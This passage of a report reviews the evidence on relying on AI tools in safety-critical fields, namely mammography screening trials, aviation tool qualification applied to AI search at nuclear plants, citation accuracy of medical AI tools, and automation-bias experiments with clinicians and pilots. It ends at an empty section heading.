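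The latest results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Some grow after the mammogram, but others were visible on it and the readers missed them.

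There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 and 93 in total. The researchers had decided beforehand that the rate with AI must not be more than 20% higher than the rate without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI group met this limit. The cancer news site ecancer reported a 12% reduction, but the interval includes 1, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

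The evidence that AI-supported screening found more cancers is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so there was no sign that more healthy women were called back for further tests. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected.

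MASAI tested the radiologists and the AI together. If a radiologist overlooked a tumour because the AI hadn't marked it, the results include that mistake. This makes the results more useful to a hospital than a test of the AI alone, provided the hospital uses the same AI in the same way. But the final results came almost five years after the first women joined in April 2021, and a supplier can release many new versions in that time.

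### How does tool qualification work?

In aviation, DO-178C is the main standard for software that runs on aircraft, and its companion DO-330 covers qualification of the tools engineers use to write and test that software. A tool needs qualification if nobody verifies its output and it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires. *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, by LDRA, a company that sells such tools, quotes the purpose of qualification as providing "confidence at least equivalent" to that of the process replaced.

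If someone verifies a tool's output, the tool needs no qualification. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a group of people who use these standards, gives the example of a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the aircraft's computer. A faulty compiler could put a dangerous error into the aircraft, but engineers' tests of the finished software also check the compiler's work.

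DO-178C has three criteria for classifying a tool that does need qualification:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error. An example is a program that turns diagrams into code, if nobody compares the code with the diagrams.
2. The tool checks something and could fail to detect an error, and engineers also use its result to justify dropping or reducing other work. An example is a code analyser whose results let them skip some later tests.
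3. The tool could fail to detect an error, but engineers rely on it only for the check it performs. An example is a program that checks whether code follows the company's coding rules.

The qualification level also depends on how serious a failure of the aircraft's software could be, from catastrophic at level A to minor at level D. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which accepts the two standards as one way to meet FAA regulations, gives the qualification level for each combination, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

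| Software level | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error, and replaces other work | Criterion 3: could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool at TQL-1 must meet 76 objectives, while one at TQL-5 must meet only 14. Most tools are at TQL-5, where the user doesn't need records of how the supplier built the tool. At the stricter levels, the supplier may have to qualify the tools it used to build the tool, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) explains.

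For the most critical software, a tool that replaces other checks has to meet a higher standard than one that performs only its own check. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that DO-178C relies on several layers of checking and that such a tool removes one. MASAI also removed a layer of checking, the second radiologist, for most mammograms.

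To qualify a tool, its users first write down what they need it to do and where they will run it. At the stricter levels, the requirements must also list how the tool can fail and how it should respond. The users then test the tool where they will use it. The approval applies only to a particular aircraft system, so a supplier can't sell a tool that is qualified for every system. If the tool or its environment changes, engineers must work out what the change affects and repeat the necessary checks.

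### Could an AI search tool qualify?

DO-330 does not cover document search, but Pothon notes that other fields may use it with their own criteria. Its logic helps illustrate what a nuclear plant would need before its engineers could stop checking an AI search tool.

Consider again the engineer who needs a torque limit for a valve. If she looks up the current procedure and establishes the limit herself, the tool is like the compiler and needs no qualification. If she copies the tool's 60 foot-pounds straight into the work instructions, the tool could insert an error into the job, as under criterion 1. She might instead write the instructions herself and ask the tool to find any conflicts with the manual. It could miss one, which resembles criterion 3. If the plant then dropped a human review because the tool had found no conflicts, criterion 2 would be the closest match. (The plant's rules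 on controlled documents would still require people to review and approve the instructions.)

To rely on the tool without a human check, the plant would need a stated purpose, a fixed version, a measured error rate for that purpose, a list of known failure conditions and a plan for requalifying the tool after changes. Measuring an error rate is closer to what is done in the medical trials than to DO-330, under which engineers mostly test a tool against written requirements. The measurement is necessary because a language model can answer a question correctly and then get a reworded version wrong.

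An AI search tool can meet the first requirement if the plant gives it a purpose narrow enough to test, such as finding the current torque limit for a named valve and showing the page. A purpose like "answer engineers' questions" is too broad to test.

A frequently updated model can't meet the requirement for a fixed version unless the plant can stop the updates. A plant that runs the model on its own computers can do this. Some cloud suppliers let customers keep using one version, but usually only until the supplier retires it. The plant would also have to keep the search software and the model's instructions unchanged. Even then, many models can give different answers to the same question, so the plant should ask each test question more than once.

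The plant can measure an error rate today, but it needs a lot of questions to show that the rate is low. If the tool gets a proportion p of answers wrong, the chance that it answers n independent questions without a mistake is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A tool that gets 1 in 1,000 questions wrong has about a 5% chance of answering 3,000 in a row correctly. The tool would therefore have to answer about 3,000 questions without an error before the plant could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1 in 1,000. If an engineer took ten minutes to establish each correct answer, the test would take 500 hours. The plant could spread this work out by hiding the tool's answers from engineers, as the TCAS trials did with hidden displays. Engineers would look up limits in the usual way while the tool answered the same questions, and someone would compare the results later. This would also test the tool on questions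 engineers really ask.

The requirement on failure conditions is harder to meet. IDx-DR gives no result when a photograph's quality is too poor, and TCAS withholds an advisory when its estimate of the other aircraft's path is too uncertain. Developers could make an AI search tool give no answer when it finds two revisions of the same procedure, or when no passage names the valve. But nobody can yet list all the questions that would lead a language model to leave out words such as "for dry threads". The plant could therefore meet the requirement only in part, and the model wouldn't reliably warn the engineer about the remaining failures.

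Requalification is possible if the plant controls when changes happen. Katz and colleagues note that even small changes to TCAS need extensive analysis before approval. Retesting an AI search tool would be easier, because software could put the same 3,000 questions to a new model overnight. People would first have to update any correct answers that had changed. Procedures are revised too often for a full test each time, so the plant could test beforehand whether the tool switches to a new limit when someone loads a revised procedure. None of this works with a cloud service whose supplier changes the model without notice, because the plant wouldn't know it needed to retest the tool.

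## How often are AI search tools wrong, and do their citations expose the errors?

A nuclear plant that tests an AI search tool on torque limits can mark every answer right or wrong, because each valve has one current limit. Most published tests use broader questions, and their headline figures mix four measures: whether the answer is right, whether it is complete, whether the cited source exists, and whether that source supports the claim.

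A tool can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose the GP asks how much of an antibiotic adults usually take, and the tool gives the correct figure with a citation. The answer is still incomplete if it doesn't mention that people with damaged kidneys need less. The cited paper may be real but not support the figure, for instance because it covers only children. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds the question of whether a source suits the reader's purpose. A trial in healthy volunteers might support the figure exactly but still be the wrong source for this patient.

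### Two comparisons with opposite results

General AI models did better than tools made for doctors in a comparison published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which comes from a long-established medical reference service. They used 500 medical exam questions and 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations with physicians' marking criteria.

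The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) contains the main objections. In the first version, an OpenAI model marked answers to OpenAI's own HealthBench questions, and one of the top scorers was also an OpenAI model. The general models might also have seen both sets of questions in training. The researchers replaced the single marker with a panel of three AI models, although these were the same three models they were testing. They also added a test with human judges.

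That test used 100 questions that clinicians had typed into the hospital's secure version of ChatGPT. Twelve US physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which tool had produced them, and three physicians rated each answer. The general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. All 12 physicians ranked the general models higher. But the ratings covered clarity as well as correctness, completeness and safety, and OpenEvidence's 2.84 for clarity lowered its average. No tool produced significantly more hallucinations or harmful content than the others.

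Later that month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence during one week, lightly reworded for privacy. A group of 149 practising physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers to questions from their own specialties. The general models this time were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

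Feng and colleagues scored each tool by its win difference, which is the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 percentage points, Claude and Gemini about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. In direct comparisons with GPT-5.5, the physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate 45% of the time and less accurate 15%. They saw no difference in the other 40%.

#### Why they disagree

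Newer general models can't be the full explanation for the reversal, because both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and it beat OpenEvidence in only one. OpenEvidence may also have changed between the studies, since the company updates it continuously.

The choice of questions probably matters more. The NYU team used real questions from users of a general model, while Feng and colleagues used real questions from OpenEvidence users, and in each study the kind of tool whose users supplied the questions did better. Doctors may learn which questions a tool handles well and take the others elsewhere, as Adam Rodman does by saving his tricky cases for a general model. However, OpenEvidence also came first when Feng and colleagues used questions from HealthBench, with a smaller lead in accuracy of 14 points.

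The two studies also judged answers differently. The NYU physicians scored each answer on its own and apparently were not matched to questions in their specialty. Feng's physicians saw two answers side by side, which makes a difference in length obvious. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its pairs, and when it wrote the longer one, its accuracy score was about even. A short answer can be fully accurate, so Feng's physicians may have been marking GPT-5.5 down for what it left out.

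Both studies also involved people with something to gain. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence says the NYU researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. The company demanded a retraction. Oermann replied that the authors had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the study. In the rival study, OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians, though none of the authors work for the company and the statistician didn't know which tool was which. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. Respondents without an OpenEvidence account also preferred it, but by a smaller margin than its users did.

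Neither study establishes how often any of the tools is wrong, because a doctor can prefer the better of two wrong answers, and a score of 3.24 out of 4 doesn't translate into a number of errors. The physicians in Feng's study typically spent about two minutes on a comparison, which leaves little time to look anything up. In the main analysis, they rated how easy each answer was to verify without seeing the citations.

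### How often the answer is right, and what it leaves out

*Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck et al., 2025) tested AI tools on 130 questions based on the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology. Neurologists marked each answer as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which tool had produced it. OpenEvidence's answers were correct 82.5% of the time. Those from Perplexity, a general AI search engine, were correct 60% to 81% of the time, depending on the version.

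The researchers then restricted Perplexity to the Academy's own website and journals, and its scores rose to between 78% and 89%, so the best restricted version did better than the specialist tool. The "inaccurate" category included answers that were partly incomplete or contained a small but misleading error, so not all the remaining answers were dangerous. About 12% of answers from the weakest version, which was unrestricted, were wrong outright.

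This test took place in March 2025, and companies have since replaced the language models behind Perplexity's versions. Current error rates are probably lower, but even the best version in this test failed to give a fully correct answer to about one question in nine. The tools invented almost no sources, so a real citation did not guarantee a correct answer.

Tools tend to score worse for completeness than for accuracy. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians from six countries asked OpenEvidence about ten common conditions. They rated 88% of its answers as completely or almost entirely accurate, but it scored 73% for comprehensiveness. The study was small, and the clinicians who rated the answers also wrote the paper.

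Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found a much wider gap. In September they put 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and marked its AI Overviews against physicians' lists of what a good answer should include and avoid. AI Overviews are summaries that the Gemini model writes above the search results. They earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness.

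These are shares of points, and an overview could lose points for omissions as well as errors, so 46% is not the share of statements that were false. More worryingly, on questions for which physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22% of the overviews made such a claim. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, did the marking, but on a sample its marks matched physicians' marks slightly more often than physicians' marks matched one another.

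A tool made for doctors should do better on this test than AI Overviews, which are for the public. But the NYU physicians gave AI Overviews 3.27 out of 4, about the same as OpenEvidence. The two studies used different questions and criteria, so a product's score in one study is a poor guide to how it would do in another.

### Do the cited sources exist?

Early chatbots were known for inventing references, and tools that search before answering have largely fixed this. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 standard prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most of the sources were recent and from influential journals.

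This is a good result on the easiest of the four measures, but Lotan and colleagues state that they did not test whether the sources supported OpenEvidence's claims. Their figures work out at about 33 citations per prompt, which would take the GP more than an hour to check at two minutes each.

Older versions of general chatbots have done much worse. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compared answers about surgery for a condition that affects boys from birth. The researchers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations. They classified 13 of DeepSeek's 39 citations and 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 as fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 citations mentioned guidelines without identifying a particular document. Newer models have replaced all three chatbots.

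### Do the sources support the claims?

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe SourceCheckup, an automated method they used for the first large test of whether medical citations support the statements they accompany. They put 800 medical questions to seven language models and examined 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of the answers, depending on the model, contained something the cited sources did not fully support. Doctors' separate assessments backed up these results.

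GPT-4o with web search was among the better performers. About 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The unsupported statements must therefore have been concentrated in certain answers. If the answers were of similar length, about six in ten statements in the faulty ones lacked support. A doctor who finds one bad citation in an answer has good reason to distrust the rest. GPT-4o is now well out of date, so current tools may have a different error rate.

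Later tests still find that many real citations do not fully support the claims they are attached to. *OpenBioRQ (2026)* tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download, on unsolved questions in biomedical research. Nearly all of the citations were real, except those from GLM-5.1, which invented some clinical trial numbers. Of 4,649 real citations, 37% fully supported the claim, 47% supported part of it and 16% pointed to the wrong paper. When a different AI model judged the citations, the share of wrong papers fell to 11%. The questions were harder than those a GP usually asks, and the test did not include the best commercial models.

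Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported 57% of the cited statements in Google's AI Overviews. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims without a citation. Overviews lacked citations more often on high-risk questions (18%) than on low-risk ones (6%).

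#### What if the tool has to quote?

A tool could save the reader some work by quoting the relevant sentence beside each claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tried this with 14 models and 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines. They instructed the models to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation, and software checked that the quoted words were in the guideline. An AI judge then decided whether the quotations alone were enough to support the whole claim. Finally, the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations. The results for five of the models were:

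| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported | Claims fully supported after the search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

Only 37% of Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported the claim, but almost all the others supported part of it. For example, a model might write that adults over 40 with diabetes should take a certain drug, and quote a sentence that recommends the drug for diabetes without mentioning age. The guideline may give the age in the next sentence. In that case the answer is correct but the quotation is too short, and the reader has to open the guideline to confirm the rest. Even after the search for better quotations, about 15% of Opus 5's claims still lacked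 full support. Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, often failed to copy the guideline's words exactly.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since this test, and none of these studies covers them. These models may well quote more fully, but GPT-5 mini did slightly better than the larger GPT-5.4, so a hospital can't assume that the most capable model will be the easiest to check.

#### Why a true claim can have the wrong citation

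*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents (2026)* found that only 30% to 46% of claims had support in the citation directly after them. Other sources cited in the same answer supported many of the rest, as did search results the chatbot had retrieved but not cited. A reader who opened only the adjacent citation might wrongly conclude that the tool had made up one of these claims.

This may be partly due to how the models work. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature? (2026)* describes a study by van Dort and Heuss that traced what happens inside a model when it cites a passage. They found that whether the model added a citation was separate from whether its statement came from that passage.

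Studies also differ on whether better-supported answers are more accurate. In the study of chatbots' web searches, claims that no retrieved source supported were less accurate than the others. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. These results are compatible because the first study assessed single claims, while the second compared whole answers with physicians' lists. An overview can make only well-supported statements and still omit something on the physicians' list. Answers can also be correct without full support, as some were in the case of nuclear regulatory documents.

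People also cite sources that don't support their claims. *Med-V1 (2026)* used a small citation-checking model, developed for the study, on 57,000 statements from clinical guidelines and found some that the cited article did not support or even contradicted. It also found that GPT-5 and GPT-4o still made fewer supported claims than human experts. A fair test of an AI tool would therefore compare it with human work on the same questions.

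*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, is the closest thing to an overall assessment for doctors. It found that OpenEvidence avoided fabricated citations and did best on structured questions that guidelines cover. The tool was less consistent on complex cases and sometimes misinterpreted sources it had cited accurately. OpenEvidence also often reinforced decisions doctors had already made. The reviewers judged the evidence thin for a tool with so many users.

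### The evidence from nuclear power and aviation

Much less evidence is available for nuclear plants. Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Nuclear Compliance*, ran one of the few tests by people who were not selling or developing a tool. They asked four general-purpose models 220 questions about an IAEA safety standard and scored the citation in each answer. An answer earned one point for citing the exact sub-clause and half a point for citing the right requirement but the wrong sub-clause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average, 0.62, which means it cited the exact sub-clause in at most 62% of its answers. GPT-5.2 had the lowest, 0.46.

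GPT-5.2's low score may be partly due to its embedding model, which was different from those used with the other three and scores lower on a general test of search. Hwang and Lee also measured how closely the answers matched the correct ones in meaning, but this kind of score can stay high when two sentences differ only in a number, and the number is mostly what an engineer looking up a torque limit needs.

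Most other tests come from a tool's own developers. In *RADIANT-LLM*, Ndum, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested a system they had built at Texas A&M University, using 12 questions from a single report on the storage of used nuclear fuel. The system scored 0.875 out of 1 for correctness, against 0.779 for ChatGPT running GPT-5.2 with web access. ChatGPT had a slightly lower hallucination rate, 0.056 against 0.083. RADIANT-LLM had a much clearer advantage in citations. Its citations led to the expected page or figure 83% of the time, while ChatGPT's never did. But only locations in that one report counted, and RADIANT-LLM already had the report in its collection.

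The researchers also varied the number of documents in the collection. With 100 documents, the system scored 0.60 for correctness and had a hallucination rate of 0.47. When they repeated the test with identical settings, correctness was 0.94 and the hallucination rate was zero. With just 12 questions, a few bad answers can change an average a lot, so a plant shouldn't rely on a single run. One of the bad answers gave a requirement for detecting plutonium but left out the accompanying limit on false alarms.

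Older tests are little help in choosing a tool now. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Nuclear Domain-Specific Data (2024)* examined ChatGPT with retrieval for Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility, but OpenAI has since replaced the models from that period. Atomic Canyon's benchmarks with Idaho National Laboratory could produce more useful figures, but the company has a product to sell, so an outside group would still need to repeat the tests.

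Public tests of written answers from aircraft manuals are even harder to find. Jo's study measured only whether the tool found the right page. Textron and webAI report how much time their tools save but not how often the answers are wrong. An airline that wants an error rate for its own manuals will probably have to measure it itself.

### What an engineer can find by opening the citation

If the tool gives a torque limit of 60 foot-pounds but the limit in the cited procedure is 45, the engineer will see the mistake as soon as she finds the right line. Citations are most useful for this kind of error, because the evidence against the answer is on the page she opens. A full quotation beside the answer would make the check faster. She should also look for any part of the answer that isn't on the page, because sources often support only part of a claim.

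The citations still won't lead her to a manufacturer's bulletin that the tool never retrieved. Agnoli and colleagues could measure what the answers left out only because physicians had already listed what each one should contain. The engineer has no such list for her valve, so she has to look in the manufacturer's index of bulletins.

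## Why do trained professionals stop checking a tool that is usually right?

A nuclear engineer probably opens every citation in her first week with an AI search tool. After three months in which the tool's answers have matched the procedures, she may open citations only when an answer looks odd. She could then miss an incorrect torque limit of 60 foot-pounds because the number looks plausible.

Suppose a tool gets one answer in 200 wrong and a professional asks it five questions every working day, or about 100 a month. She has about a 61% chance of getting through a month without a wrong answer. If she checks every answer, she finds a mistake roughly every two months. If she then starts checking only half of them, she finds one about every four months, and the tool seems to her to have improved.

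### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute this lapse in checking to how people divide their attention. People with several things to watch look most often at whatever seems most likely to go wrong. Each time the automation works, they have a little less reason to look at it, so they check it less and notice fewer of its failures. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. It tends to last until a failure too obvious to miss makes people watch closely again.

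The two psychologists distinguish complacency, which means monitoring automation too little, from automation bias. They conclude that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. People become complacent when other work competes for their attention. The psychologists find both problems in experts as well as beginners, and conclude that practice doesn't cure complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

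An experiment that Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 1993 shows that people catch fewer of an automated system's failures when they have other work to do. Participants did two tasks by hand while automation watched a set of engine gauges for them. They caught only about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught most failures in either case. Participants with other work and no recent reason to suspect the automation missed failures they could have seen because they weren't looking for them.

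Neville Moray, another psychologist, objected to calling this complacency. He argued that a person who watches a very reliable machine only occasionally may be using his time well, and that even someone who watches exactly as often as he should will miss some failures. So the engineer who stops opening citations isn't necessarily lazy, but by signing, she states that she verified the number, however likely it was to be right.

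### The engine that wasn't on fire

Much of the early evidence on automation bias came from flight simulators. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues reported on 25 airline pilots who had flown simulated trips in a highly automated cockpit. The automation sometimes made a mistake, such as loading the wrong altitude after an instruction from air traffic control. The pilots missed about half of these errors, though they could have spotted them on their displays.

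The simulator also showed a false engine-fire message while the engine's other instruments stayed normal. The pilots shut the engine down, although they had said on a questionnaire that such a message alone wouldn't be enough reason to do so. Afterwards, many remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. This is a reason for caution about studies that ask people how they check, such as the interviews with German trainee GPs, because someone who didn't check may sincerely remember doing so.

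In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and a colleague, students monitored gauges with or without an automated aid. Those without the aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events. When the aid did not flag those same events, students who had it responded to only 59%, even though they had the same gauges and knew the gauges were more reliable than the aid.

The same researchers then tested some obvious remedies, including adding a second person. Two-person crews missed unannounced problems and followed false instructions as often as people working alone, first in a study of students and then in one of professional pilots. Both crew members could see the same aid, so their errors had high dependence. Training students about automation bias worked better than Parasuraman and Manzey's summary suggests, since it reduced commission errors, but it did not reduce omission errors. People can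 learn to question an alert, but nothing prompts them to check when an alert fails to appear.

Telling the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This finding alone doesn't prove that feeling accountable causes people to check, because careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. A later experiment provides stronger evidence. Students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for other parts of the task, such as speed.

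### Do people skip the harder checks?

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, and found automation bias even when people were doing a single task. Psychologists had mostly assumed that it occurs only when people are doing several things at once. The single tasks usually involved diagnosing a problem and required a complicated check, with many pieces of information to compare. Lyell and Coiera suggested that mental effort was the common factor. But the studies reported automation bias in very different ways, and few had compared it statistically with a control group.

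*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) reports a direct test in which 120 Australian medical students in their last two years prescribed medicines for simulated patients. In each case, one medicine on the list was dangerous for that patient. In some cases software gave correct alerts, in others it missed the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one, and in the rest there was no software. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time. The researchers had told them that the alerts could be wrong and to trust the reference if the two disagreed.

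With no software, students who opened the reference spent about 34% of their time reading it. This fell to 18% with correct alerts and 27% with incorrect ones. When the software failed to flag the dangerous medicine, fewer students looked it up than when they had no software. More than half of the students acted on the false alarm and left out a medicine that was safe for the patient.

Half of the cases were harder, with more facts about the patient and eight medicines to prescribe instead of three. Students were about as likely to look up the dangerous medicine in these cases as in the easy ones, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier report on the same experiment, found that difficulty had no effect on errors caused by the software. But students spent 20% of their time reading in the harder cases, compared with 34% in the easy ones. Since the harder cases took about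 twice as long, students read for roughly a minute in either case. In the harder cases they had more than twice as many medicines to cover in that minute, so they probably checked less thoroughly.

The experiment also counts against the idea that overload causes these errors. Students who missed the dangerous medicine reported less mental effort than those who caught it. Perhaps some of them made less effort because they were relying on the software.

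Opening the right page often didn't prevent the error. Of the students who had wrong alerts and looked up the dangerous medicine, 46% prescribed it anyway. The rate was still 35% among those who looked it up without any software, so the page was also easy to misread or skim. An engineer could likewise open the procedure, see a table of torque limits and close it without noticing that her valve is in the row marked 45. A plant that recorded only whether its staff opened citations would count this as a check.

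### Experienced readers and wrong suggestions

One might expect experts to do better, and to some extent they do. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

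| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to reject a wrong suggestion, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Correct suggestions probably helped them, so the first column does not show how well they would have done alone. As Sánchez points out, real systems are wrong much less often than this one, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

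AI can also mislead mammogram readers by marking nothing. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. The size of the drop is uncertain because the group was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. The engineer has a similar problem with the manufacturer's bulletin.

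Professionals may trust wrong advice from a person as readily as wrong advice from a machine. In another experiment, physicians received the same wrong advice and were told that it came from either AI or a human expert. Their accuracy suffered about equally either way. This fits with the weakness of primed checks in hospitals, where a nurse is told what result to expect before checking a colleague's work.

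#### Do explanations help?

In a study published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice when an AI is wrong. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Some then saw ratings from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, rate pneumonia as highly likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points.

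Other clinicians saw the same biased ratings with an explanation highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The highlighted areas sometimes had nothing to do with the disease, which should have been a warning. These clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference from the group without explanations could easily be due to chance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, also concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

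Unlike a highlighted X-ray, a citation leads to evidence that exists separately from the model. The engineer can compare the tool's number with the procedure, whereas the clinicians could only judge whether the highlighting made sense. The *JAMA* result therefore doesn't show that citations are useless. But a citation helps the engineer only if she opens it, and a row of them at the end of an answer may reassure her even if she doesn't.

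Most of these experiments used invented cases, but doctors have also accepted computer errors with real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms (heart tracings) that a computer had wrongly interpreted as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong interpretation in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. Clinicians corrected most of the errors, so the much higher acceptance rates in some experiments may not be typical of practice.

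### The Lahore trial

Alerts and image ratings are short, but language models can give longer written advice. A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested whether doctors also follow such advice when it is wrong. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, names institutions in Lahore, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

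Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary medical references and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the recommendations unchanged and another 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who didn't know which group a physician was in marked the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

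Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points.

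This is fairly strong evidence that trained doctors can follow wrong written advice even when reading it is optional. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because every participant had received it and doctors without it might have done worse.

The trial also doesn't establish that flawed advice was worse than no advice. Physicians in the comparison group had correct recommendations for all six cases, so some of the gap may come from help that the other group didn't get. Separating that from actual harm would require a third group without ChatGPT. Other studies did compare flawed advice with no advice. In the *JAMA* study, biased ratings made clinicians less accurate than they had been without AI. Liu and colleagues describe a simulated study of 223 health care professionals with the same result, although correct advice greatly improved their decisions.

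Errors in half the cases are also far more than a doctor would meet with a current tool, so the gap is a poor guide to how many patients would be harmed in practice. It may even understate how readily doctors accept each wrong answer, because a doctor who notices one bad recommendation has reason to suspect the next, and people tend to miss things they rarely encounter. The cases were written summaries, so the doctors couldn't ask the patient another question. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has since tested whether a behavioural nudge would reduce the problem.

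### Evidence that professionals keep thinking

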